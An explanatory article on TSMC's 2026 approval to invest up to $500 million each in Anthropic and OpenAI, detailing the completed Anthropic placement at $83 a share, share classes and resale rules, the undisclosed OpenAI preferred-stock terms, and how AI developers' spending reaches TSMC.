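# TSMC's $1 billion investment in OpenAI and Anthropic

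## The companies and the decision of 10 November 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. On 10 November 2026 its board approved buying up to $500 million of stock in each of two companies that depend on such chips, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 19 November TSMC announced that a subsidiary had bought almost exactly $500 million of Anthropic stock. The subsidiary paid $83 a share, the price Anthropic set in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. For OpenAI, TSMC named the type of stock, preferred, but gave no price, date or percentage stake. The OpenAI purchase was still only authorised when webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic* (2026) appeared on 20 November.

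### What TSMC does

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. A designer such as Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom decides what a chip should do and how to lay out its circuits, then sends the design to TSMC. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which yields many copies of the chip. The designer pays TSMC for the work and sells the chips under its own name.

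Some chip companies, such as Intel, have long designed chips and made them in their own factories. TSMC (2026) says it pioneered a different arrangement, the "pure-play" foundry, when it was founded in 1987. A pure-play foundry makes chips only for other companies and sells none of its own. The reason is mostly commercial. A designer has to show its foundry its most valuable plans and rely on it for supply, and is more willing to do both if the foundry is not a competitor.

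That is why TSMC, the company at the centre of AI manufacturing, sells no AI processors or chatbots of its own. It earns money from AI by making chips for companies that do. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, for use in phones, cars and consumer electronics as well as high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. Its factories had capacity for more than 17 million 12-inch equivalent wafers that year.

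### What OpenAI and Anthropic sell

OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT, and Anthropic's is Claude. Individuals and companies pay for subscriptions, and software firms that build the models into their own products pay by the amount of text the models process and generate.

Training a model and running it for customers both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and adjust every parameter slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

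A common rule of thumb puts the work at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years to finish that, so the developer spreads the job across many chips. With 10,000 chips it would take about a week, and in practice longer, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

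Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, roughly two operations per parameter, but every answer uses more chip time. Unlike an ordinary software company, an AI developer usually cannot add a million customers without adding a lot of hardware. As OpenAI and Anthropic grow, they need more chips, and some of their spending reaches TSMC, largely through chip designers and cloud computing companies.

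### Common stock, preferred stock and public benefit corporations

TSMC's board approved a different type of stock in each company, and the difference affects what a buyer gets.

Common stock is the ordinary form of ownership in a company. Its holders share in whatever the company is worth after it has paid everyone with a prior claim. Common stock usually carries votes on matters such as electing directors, but a company can create a class without them, as Anthropic did with its Class N stock. TSMC bought Class N stock, while the public bought Class A.

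Preferred stock gives its holders priority over common stockholders, usually including the right to be repaid first if the company is sold or winds up. Suppose investors put $500 million into preferred stock with this right, and a buyer later pays $800 million for the company. The preferred holders can claim their $500 million, and the common holders divide the remaining $300 million. If the company sold for $400 million, the common holders would get nothing. If the company does very well, preferred holders can generally convert their shares to common stock and share in the gain.

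These terms are typical, but TSMC's announcement did not give the terms for OpenAI. Private companies usually raise money by selling preferred stock, and most convert it into common stock when they list on an exchange. That probably explains why the board approved common stock in Anthropic, which was about to list, and preferred stock in OpenAI, though TSMC gave no reason.

Both developers are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), as their legal names, "Anthropic, PBC" and "OpenAI Group PBC", indicate. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic (2026) states its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term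 benefit of humanity".

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that can pay dividends, sell stock and list its shares on an exchange. Its shareholders accept, however, that the directors may give up some profit for the company's stated purpose.

### The two resolutions

The board took up the two purchases among its regular quarterly business, at a meeting that also approved the third-quarter accounts and raised the dividend. A detailed account of the resolutions comes from a reporter at the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 黃 (2026), in *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic*. In English, the two approvals run roughly as follows:

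- **Anthropic:** to subscribe for common stock of Anthropic, PBC, for not more than $500 million, at a price per share that depends on the price of Anthropic's IPO.
- **OpenAI:** to subscribe for preferred stock of OpenAI Group PBC, for not more than $500 million.

To "subscribe" for stock normally means to buy new shares from the company that issues them, so the money goes to the company rather than to an earlier shareholder. A second Taiwanese reporter, 林 (2026), gave the same terms for both purchases in *台積電董事會決議 Q3 配息調升至 9 元新高*. On the evening of the meeting, 东方财富网's *台积电：董事会核准以不超5亿美元认购Anthropic普通股* (2026) carried TSMC's notice on Anthropic, with the same limit and pricing rule.

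Only the Anthropic approval specified how the price would be set. For OpenAI, the board approved a type of stock and a maximum sum. 黃 cautioned against treating both purchases as participation in an IPO, because TSMC had tied only one of them to an offering.

TSMC bought its Anthropic shares in a private placement, a sale of new shares to chosen investors that Anthropic ran alongside its public offering, rather than in the IPO itself, according to a Business Today article that Newtalk新聞 ran as *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司！拆解護國神山兩路策略 押寶下一個「類輝達」* (2026). TSMC paid the IPO price for the shares.

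The words "not more than" allow TSMC's managers to spend up to $500 million on each company but do not oblige them to spend it. TSMC words other approvals in the same way. In August 2026 the board approved an image-sensor joint venture with Sony's chip business, and the release from TSMC (2026) put the share subscription at "not more than 282 billion Japanese yen".

The $1 billion figure is therefore the sum of two upper limits. Design & Reuse's title, *TSMC Invests $1 Billion in OpenAI, Anthropic*, could suggest that TSMC had already spent the money. 林's headline also gave $1 billion without qualification, although the article described it as a maximum. Chen (2026) was more careful in *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*, for the trade publication DIGITIMES, writing that TSMC had "approved investments of up to US$500 million each".

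TSMC could not have completed the Anthropic purchase on 10 November because the shares did not yet have a price. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), Anthropic began its roadshow that day, the round of presentations at which a company and its banks find out what investors will pay. Anthropic was then suggesting $70 to $78 a share. The private placement depended on the IPO going ahead, among other conditions, so TSMC could not have used its approval if Anthropic had postponed the listing.

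At the same meeting, the directors approved about $40.9 billion for factories, equipment and related spending, roughly forty times the combined limit on the two stock purchases. They also approved up to $500 million to set up a new investment company.

### From approval to purchase

The dates show how far each purchase had got at each point.

- **10 November:** TSMC's board approves both purchases, up to $500 million each. Anthropic starts its roadshow.
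- **13 November:** Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operating officer of TSMC, speaks to foreign media in Japan. As Newtalk新聞 reported, Zhang said that investing in Anthropic and OpenAI would strengthen the AI ecosystem in which TSMC takes part.
- **18 November:** Anthropic sets its IPO price on Wednesday night at $83, above the range it had suggested, as recorded by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*.
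- **19 November:** Anthropic files its final prospectus, and its Class A stock begins trading on the Nasdaq exchange. TSMC announces that its subsidiary TSMC Partners has bought Class N stock.
- **20 November:** Anthropic announces that both the IPO and the private placement have closed. The OpenAI purchase is still an authorisation in that day's report from webindia123.

When Zhang gave the interview, Anthropic's shares still had no final price and TSMC had not reported buying stock in either company. Zhang was explaining a decision to invest, so the remarks are evidence about TSMC's reasons but do not show that it had bought any shares.

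The notice of 19 November turned the Anthropic approval into a purchase. 钛媒体's *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票* gave the total from that notice as $499,999,968. This is $32 below the board's ceiling, and one more share would have cost $83, so TSMC bought as much as the board allowed. The buyer, TSMC Partners, is a subsidiary that TSMC set up in the British Virgin Islands in 1998 to hold stakes in chip companies and make other investments.

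A purchase of this kind is complete at closing, when the buyer pays and the seller transfers the shares. On 20 November, Anthropic confirmed the closing and listed TSMC Partners among seven companies that had bought Class N stock at $83. The buyer and the seller have each reported the same transaction at the same price, so there is little doubt that it happened.

For OpenAI, the equivalent evidence would be a notice from TSMC giving the number of shares, the price and the total, or a statement from OpenAI that it had issued the stock. The approval of 10 November includes none of these figures. It only allowed TSMC's managers to buy OpenAI preferred stock, up to a set amount.

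## How the Anthropic purchase worked

TSMC Partners committed $500 million to Anthropic before anyone knew how many shares the money would buy. The number depended on the IPO price, which Anthropic and its banks set eight days after TSMC's board approved the purchase.

### A private sale alongside a public one

Before an IPO, US law requires a company to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, and publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. A company can skip registration if it sells only to a few experienced investors who can judge the risks for themselves. The buyers in such a sale, called a private placement, cannot immediately resell their shares to the public.

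Anthropic ran both sales at once, in roughly this order:

1. Anthropic told investors how many shares it planned to offer and the price range it expected, $70 to $78.
2. Each private buyer committed a sum in dollars and agreed to pay the IPO price, whatever that turned out to be. Anthropic named TSMC Partners as one of seven such buyers in a filing of 10 November, EconoTimes reported, the same day TSMC's board met.
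3. During the roadshow, the banks selling the IPO shares, called underwriters, collected orders from public investors.
4. Anthropic and the underwriters chose a single price. In its pricing notice of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) put it at $83 and the size of the offering at 980 million shares, up from the 825 million it had first proposed.
5. Each private buyer's dollars, divided by $83, gave its number of shares.
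6. The IPO closed on 20 November, and the private placement closed straight after it.

The private placement depended on the IPO, but Anthropic could still have listed if the seven buyers had failed to pay. The placement also needed approval from Anthropic's existing stockholders, which Anthropic had obtained by the time it filed its final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Each buyer was responsible only for its own commitment. TSMC would not have had to cover Nvidia's $10 billion if Nvidia had backed out.

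### From dollars to shares

The calculation for TSMC is a single division:

shares = $500,000,000 ÷ IPO price, rounded down to a whole share

At $83 a share, $500 million would buy 6,024,096.39 shares, so TSMC Partners received 6,024,096 shares and paid $499,999,968. The table shows how many shares it would have received at the bottom, middle and top of the price range Anthropic first suggested.

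| IPO price | Shares for TSMC | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 7,142,857 | $499,999,990 |
| $74 | 6,756,756 | $499,999,944 |
| $78 | 6,410,256 | $499,999,968 |
| $83 (final) | 6,024,096 | $499,999,968 |

The cost barely changes from row to row, which is why TSMC's board could approve a spending limit before the share price was set. If TSMC had instead agreed to buy a fixed 6,756,756 shares, the number that $500 million would buy at $74 each, it would have paid about $561 million at $83, more than the board had allowed.

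TSMC could not control how much of Anthropic it would get. The final price was $9 above the middle of the range, so TSMC received 732,660 fewer shares, or about 11% less, than it would have at $74. Anthropic's existing owners gained because Anthropic had to issue fewer new shares to raise the same money. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the higher price reduced the number of new shares by about 38.1 million across all seven buyers.

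### The seven buyers

TSMC's commitment was the smallest of the seven, as Newtalk新聞 noted before the IPO. Cape Fear Advisors took the share counts below from Anthropic's final prospectus. The percentages are based on the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the IPO and the placement, not counting any extra shares for the underwriters.

| Buyer | Amount | Class N shares at $83 | Part of Anthropic bought |
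|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120,481,927 | 0.91% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30,120,481 | 0.23% |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12,048,192 | 0.09% |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6,024,096 | 0.05% |
| **Total** | **$26.0 billion** | **313,253,007** | **2.37%** |

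These counts add up exactly to the total in Anthropic's closing notice. They also confirm that Anthropic rounded down to whole shares. Google's $10 billion divided by $83 is 120,481,927.71, and Google received 120,481,927 shares.

TSMC supplied about 1.9% of the money in the private placement and about 0.4% of the combined total for the placement and the IPO. That total was about $119.5 billion, including about $2 billion that went to existing stockholders who sold shares. Anthropic's finances would have been almost the same without TSMC's money.

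Some of the $26.0 billion had already been committed. Google's purchase used up $10 billion of financing it had already agreed to provide, and AMD's counted towards an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic received $12.5 billion of this money at once, and the financing it could later draw from the two companies fell by the same amount.

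Nvidia may belong in the same group. In 2025 it disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors linked the new purchase to that agreement but said this was its own inference. Neither Zinner nor Cape Fear Advisors connected TSMC's $500 million to any earlier commitment.

All seven buyers supply Anthropic or the industry behind it, and some also lend it money or lease it equipment. TSMC is unusual among them because it supplies Anthropic mostly indirectly, by making chips that other buyers design.

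### Amazon's fixed number of shares

Amazon also received Anthropic stock at the IPO, but it had fixed the number of shares years earlier rather than the dollar amount. It held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon had lent $6.2 billion through these notes, which converted into 1,840,444,962 shares of Class N stock. That is about $3.37 a share, compared with the $83 that TSMC paid.

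With the number of shares fixed, a higher IPO price made Amazon's claim more valuable:

1.84 billion × $74 ≈ $136.2 billion

1.84 billion × $83 ≈ $152.8 billion

The $9 difference left TSMC with 732,660 fewer shares and added about $16.6 billion to the value of Amazon's claim. If Amazon's $6.2 billion had converted at the IPO price, as the seven buyers' money did, Amazon would have received only about 75 million shares.

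Amazon could not convert all its notes at once because its agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 12%. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reported this cap. Notes covering 292,768,653 shares converted at the IPO. The rest, covering about 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic has to repay in cash any that remain at maturity.

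After the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the shares outstanding, including stock it had owned before. That is above the 12% cap, so the cap is probably based on a share count that includes more than the shares outstanding.

Each time some of the rollover notes convert, Anthropic issues new shares, and TSMC's 6,024,096 shares become a slightly smaller part of the company.

Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current market value, so when its share price rises, the debt grows and its reported results get worse. At $83 a share, the noteholders' claim was worth about $22.3 billion more than the value Anthropic had last recorded. TSMC's purchase created no such debt because Anthropic issued shares for cash and owed TSMC no repayment.

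### What TSMC's shares carry

TSMC received Class N stock, which carries the same economic interest per share as the Class A stock sold to the public. If Anthropic pays a dividend or another company buys it, Class N holders should receive as much per share as Class A holders. Class N stock converts into Class A in certain transfers, so a later owner may get the voting rights that TSMC lacks.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside holders, already had Class N stock, so Anthropic did not create this arrangement only for the seven private buyers. Anthropic also has a single Class F share with the opposite rights to Class N. According to Zinner, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The Class A shares carry the other 49.9%.

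**Price and fees.** The seven buyers got no discount on the public price, though buyers in private placements often ask for one because shares that are hard to resell are worth less to them. Anthropic paid no underwriting fee on the private placement, whereas in the IPO it paid underwriters about 56 cents on each $83 share. At that rate, the fee would have been about $3.4 million on TSMC's shares and about $176 million on all seven purchases.

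People who own stock before an IPO usually sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. This protects the share price from heavy early selling. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the private buyers' shares carry no lock-up.

**Resale.** TSMC's Anthropic shares are "restricted securities" because Anthropic did not register the private sale with the SEC. TSMC can resell them to the public only if the resale is registered or exempt from registration, so it could not have sold them on Nasdaq immediately.

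The usual exemption is Rule 144 under the Securities Act of 1933. If the company has been filing public reports for at least 90 days and is up to date with them, an investor generally has to hold restricted shares for six months before selling them publicly. After a year, an investor with no control over the company can sell even if the reports are late. TSMC paid in full at the closing on 20 November 2026, so under the six-month rule it could begin selling publicly around 20 May 2027.

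TSMC could sell sooner in a private deal with another large investor who accepts the same kind of restriction, probably at a discount. Anthropic could also register the shares for resale. Otherwise, although TSMC has no lock-up, the six-month rule delays an ordinary sale on Nasdaq for about as long as a typical lock-up would.

webindia123 reported that TSMC would pay "in a lump sum in accordance with Rule 144". The rule concerns resale, not payment, so TSMC's notice probably listed two separate terms: payment all at once, and limits on selling the shares later.

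### How much of Anthropic TSMC owns

TSMC owns less than one-twentieth of one percent of Anthropic. The exact figure depends on which shares go into the total. Cape Fear Advisors drew several totals from the final prospectus:

| Way of counting | Total shares | TSMC's part |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the IPO and placement | 13,219,642,276 | 0.0456% |
| The same, with the underwriters' extra shares | 13,366,642,276 | 0.0451% |
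| Fully diluted | 18,137,587,875 | 0.0332% |

Anthropic confirmed in its closing notice that the underwriters had used their option to buy all 147 million extra shares, so those shares existed at closing and count as outstanding. The 0.0451% figure is therefore the best measure of TSMC's stake at closing, about one share in every 2,200.

The fully diluted count adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. These include shares for employees' stock options and unvested stock awards, for Amazon's rollover notes, and for promises under a donation-matching programme, as well as shares held back from acquisitions. The rollover notes account for nearly a third of the difference between 13.22 billion and 18.14 billion shares.

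Employee options add fewer shares to the count than they cover, because employees have to pay to exercise them. The calculation assumes that Anthropic would spend that money buying back shares at the market price. For example, if an employee exercised options on 100 shares at a hypothetical price of $20.75 each, Anthropic would receive $2,075. That is enough to buy back 25 shares at $83, so the count would rise by only 75.

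webindia123 gave TSMC's stake as 0.03%. That matches the fully diluted count. On the shares outstanding, the rounded figure would be 0.05%.

The same choice explains why news reports disagreed about Anthropic's value. At the IPO price, 13.22 billion shares were worth about $1.10 trillion and 18.14 billion were worth about $1.51 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a figure that fits the 13.22 billion shares outstanding. webindia123 reported about $1.5 trillion at the IPO and $1.44 trillion at the end of the first day, but the shares rose 17% that day, so the two figures cannot come from the same share count.

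The safer way to value TSMC's stake is to multiply its 6,024,096 shares by the share price. Combining a percentage from one report with a valuation from another can easily give the wrong figure. For example, 0.03% of $1.3 trillion is $390 million, but the stake was worth about $585 million at that day's close.

### What the stake has been worth

Once the placement closed, TSMC held a fixed number of shares, so every $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the stake by about $6 million. Class N stock does not trade on Nasdaq, but it has the same economic interest as Class A, so the Class A price is a reasonable guide to its value.

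| Date | Price per share | Value of TSMC's shares | Compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | $500.0 million | – |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 | $671.7 million | +$171.7 million |
| 19 November, closing price | $97.17 | $585.4 million | +$85.4 million |
| 20 November, closing price | $88.91 | $535.6 million | +$35.6 million |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $725 million | about +$225 million |

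On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the IPO price and closed 17% above it, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

On 20 November, the day TSMC's purchase closed, the shares fell back to nearly $83 before recovering to $88.91. TSMC had therefore paid about 7% less than the market price at the end of that day, which partly made up for the limits on resale.

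Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that the shares then fell below the IPO price within a week of listing, which put TSMC's stake below the $500 million it had cost. By 4 December they were about 45% above the IPO price, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that price TSMC had a paper profit of about $225 million, but it could not expect to start selling on Nasdaq under Rule 144 for more than five months.

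## What is known about the OpenAI purchase

For the OpenAI purchase, TSMC gave only the issuer, the type of stock and the $500 million ceiling. It left out four things:

- the price per share, or any rule for setting it
- the funding round, if any, in which OpenAI would sell the stock
- the rights attached to the stock
- the date on which the purchase would close

On the day of the board meeting, 黃 wrote that the sum invested, the size of the stake and the timetable would not be known until further disclosure. TSMC disclosed those details for Anthropic nine days later. webindia123's report of 20 November still described the OpenAI purchase only as authorised, and neither 黃 nor 林 mentioned a deadline for it.

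### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI was partway through a funding round when TSMC's board met. Private companies usually raise money this way. They agree on a price per share with their main investors, then sell new shares at that price to a larger group, often in several batches over weeks or months.

The round replaced a listing that OpenAI had postponed. In mid-September investors were offering to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. Bloomberg reported an original target of at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, as summarized by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. Investors cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the target at up to $30 billion and the valuation at $1.5 trillion.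 AI stocks then fell sharply, and OpenAI settled for less money at a lower valuation.

On 6 November, investors wired OpenAI about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more. The valuation was about 47% higher than in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

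All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The reports do agree on the main figures. 杨 listed the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price in the first batch of investors, with SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz also in the round. Reuters also named MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

Later reports disagree about how much OpenAI had collected. On 12 November, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relayed a social media post about a CNBC story, which put the total at $15 billion. On 2 December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), based on Financial Times reporting, put it at about $11 billion and reported that OpenAI had extended the round. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. The $11 billion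 figure is a safer estimate of cash received because it matches what Bloomberg and Reuters reported in early November.

Pritchard linked the delay to Anthropic's listing, which gave investors a public company to compare OpenAI with. The comparison is awkward for OpenAI because Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster. Deutscher reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI ended the same quarter with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), up 77%. An investor buying at a $1.25 trillion valuation would pay about 25 times that revenue.

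### Whether TSMC is buying in this round

TSMC's $500 million is probably part of this round, though this is an inference. The board approved the purchase four days after the first $11 billion arrived, while OpenAI was still looking for up to $9 billion. TSMC would also be buying newly issued preferred stock, the kind usually sold in such rounds.

OpenAI could still sell preferred stock to TSMC under a separate agreement, with a different price and different rights, or TSMC could wait for a later round.

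Reuters and 杨 did not name TSMC among the investors, but both articles came out on 7 November, three days before the board voted, so they could hardly have included TSMC among the buyers who had already paid. If TSMC joined the round and spent the full amount, it would supply 2.5% of a $20 billion total.

### How preferred stock works

Preferred stock is part loan and part share because its holders have the right to be repaid first and the option to convert. The company's charter and its agreements with investors set the terms, a few of which determine most of the stock's value.

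The repayment right is a fixed claim called a liquidation preference. It is usually "1x", meaning the holder gets back what it paid and no more. It applies when the company is sold or wound up, not when its valuation falls, so an investor whose shares have halved in value cannot use it to get its money back.

Most preferred stock is "non-participating", so the holder has to choose between the fixed claim and a common stockholder's share of the proceeds. A holder of "participating" preferred stock receives the fixed claim first and then also shares in what is left, which leaves less for the other stockholders.

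An investor's payout in a sale also depends on rank, with lenders paid before all stockholders. Among preferred holders, the newest investors are sometimes paid first, but often all of them rank equally. If they rank equally and the sale raises too little to repay them all, they share the shortfall in proportion to their claims. For example, if preferred holders have claims totaling $200 billion and a sale leaves $100 billion for them, an investor owed $500 million would receive $250 million.

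Preferred stock usually converts into common stock at an IPO, which ends the repayment right. Charters commonly require all preferred holders to convert if the offering is above a minimum size or price.

Some late-round investors negotiate protection against a disappointing IPO. One such term, a ratchet, gives them extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid.

### A worked example

TSMC has not disclosed its terms, so the example below rests on assumptions:

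- TSMC spends the full $500 million at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which already includes the new money.
- Its stock has a 1x, non-participating preference and ranks equally with all other preferred stock.
- Each preferred share converts into one common share, and conversion is automatic at an IPO.
- OpenAI issues no more shares and pays no dividends, and the later values are what remains after it has paid its debts.

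TSMC's part of the company would then be:

$500 million ÷ $1.25 trillion = 0.0004, or 0.04%

That is one share in every 2,500. If the $1.25 trillion was instead the valuation before the new investment ("pre-money"), a $20 billion round would bring the total to $1.27 trillion, and TSMC would own slightly less, about 0.0394%.

The table shows what the holding would be worth if OpenAI's value later halved, stayed the same or doubled. The second column is for a holder of the same number of common shares, who has no right to repayment.

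| OpenAI's later value | Common stock | Preferred stock, if OpenAI is sold | Preferred stock, if OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $625 billion | $250 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| $1.25 trillion | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $2.5 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The repayment right matters in only one of the six preferred-stock outcomes, a sale at less than the price TSMC paid. TSMC would then claim its $500 million instead of converting. At a valuation of $2.5 trillion, it would convert, because its 0.04% of the company would be worth twice as much.

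The extra $250 million in a low-priced sale would come from other stockholders. If OpenAI fills the $20 billion round, the buyers in it would own 1.6% of the company. If all of them have the same right as TSMC and nobody else does, they would take their $20 billion first in a sale at $625 billion, leaving $605 billion for the other 98.4% of the shares. The same number of common shares as TSMC holds would then be worth about $246 million, a little less than the $250 million in the table.

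If TSMC instead held participating stock, it would collect about $1.5 billion from a sale at $2.5 trillion, because it would get its $500 million back plus 0.04% of the rest. If its shares had a full ratchet, a listing at $625 billion would give TSMC twice as many shares, worth about $500 million instead of $250 million.

The repayment right is probably worth less than it sounds because OpenAI is so large. Few buyers could pay $625 billion, and competition authorities would closely examine most of those that could. OpenAI's investors are much more likely to get their money out through a stock market listing, which ends the right under the usual terms. The right would matter most if OpenAI ran into serious trouble and had to sell itself or close.

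### The two purchases compared

The Anthropic column in this table describes a completed purchase. Much of the OpenAI column describes typical terms for preferred stock in a private company, because TSMC has not disclosed its own.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $83 a share, the same as in the IPO | Not disclosed; the round under way valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
| Rank | Common stock, behind lenders and any preferred stock | Preferred stock, normally behind lenders and ahead of common stock |
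| Ease of sale | No lock-up; public resale possible from about 20 May 2027 | No public market; private companies usually restrict transfers |
| Public information | Prospectus, regular financial reports and a daily share price | No duty to publish such reports; figures come mostly from the press and OpenAI's own statements |

TSMC can check the value of its Anthropic shares every trading day. With OpenAI stock, it would have to rely on the price from the latest funding round, which may be months old. A valuation based on that price can also overstate the company's worth. A headline figure such as $1.25 trillion normally multiplies the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares, many of which are common shares with weaker rights.

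Private valuations are usually fully diluted, so OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is best compared with Anthropic's fully diluted value at the IPO price, about $1.51 trillion. On that basis, $500 million bought 0.033% of Anthropic and would buy about 0.04% of OpenAI.

### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Deutscher, and the private round is meant to help cover its costs until then. Deutscher cited a July report by The Information that OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, far more than the $20 billion the round would raise if filled. OpenAI has also been working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors, 杨 reported.

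OpenAI's listing could be delayed again. The company has already postponed once, and on 2 December it was still trying to finish the funding round that was supposed to finance it until the next attempt.

If OpenAI goes public in the United States, its filings could reveal some of the details TSMC left out. A company registering a U.S. IPO must describe the unregistered stock it sold in the previous three years, including the dates, the amounts and what the buyers paid. OpenAI could describe the buyers as a group without naming TSMC, but its charter would show the rights attached to each series of preferred stock.

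OpenAI's banks would probably ask existing holders, including TSMC, to sign a lock-up. If it lasted 180 days, TSMC could start selling around July 2027 after a January 2027 listing, or around June 2028 after a December 2027 listing.

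## How the developers' spending reaches TSMC's factories

TSMC's $1 billion limit on the two stock purchases is less than 1% of the about $176 billion in revenue it expects in 2026. Very little of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing goes directly to TSMC. The money passes through cloud companies, server makers and chip designers, each of which keeps some.

### The path of a dollar

AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which own data centres. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before Anthropic made its prospectus public, cites press reports that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business and agreed to pay xAI, a rival AI developer, $1.25 billion a month for computing.

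A developer can also lease equipment. The lessor buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and the developer pays rent that covers the price plus interest. Augment put one reported Anthropic chip lease at about $36 billion. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and also lends it money.

The money for a new AI server usually moves in this order:

1. The developer pays a cloud company or a lessor. A cloud company uses the money to cover electricity, buildings, staff and the cost of its servers, and keeps the rest as profit.
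2. The cloud company buys servers from a manufacturer such as Foxconn, which puts AI processors together with other chips, circuit boards, cables and cooling. Server makers usually work on thin margins.
3. The server maker or the cloud company pays a chip designer, such as Nvidia, for the AI processors.
4. The chip designer pays TSMC to make and package the processors, and pays a memory company for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside each processor.

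The widest margins are near the end of the chain. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making a company's products. Nvidia reported about 71% for the financial year that ended in January 2026. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Memory is scarce, and some memory makers now have higher margins than either company. On TSMC's July earnings call, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86% (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

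TSMC makes a typical AI processor on a silicon wafer, then mounts it next to several stacks of memory on a thin connecting layer so that data can move between them quickly. This second step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version of it is CoWoS. Advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

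The chip designer generally buys the memory, so TSMC earns nothing on most of it. A small exception is the base die, the bottom chip in a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which connects the stack to the processor. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

### How much of the dollar reaches TSMC

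No company publishes this figure, but it can be estimated roughly from the accounts of TSMC and Nvidia. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in an AI data centre, brought in a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue. That revenue was $122 billion, so accelerators brought in roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, reported data-centre revenue of about $194 billion for its year to January 2026.

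$22 billion ÷ $194 billion ≈ 11%

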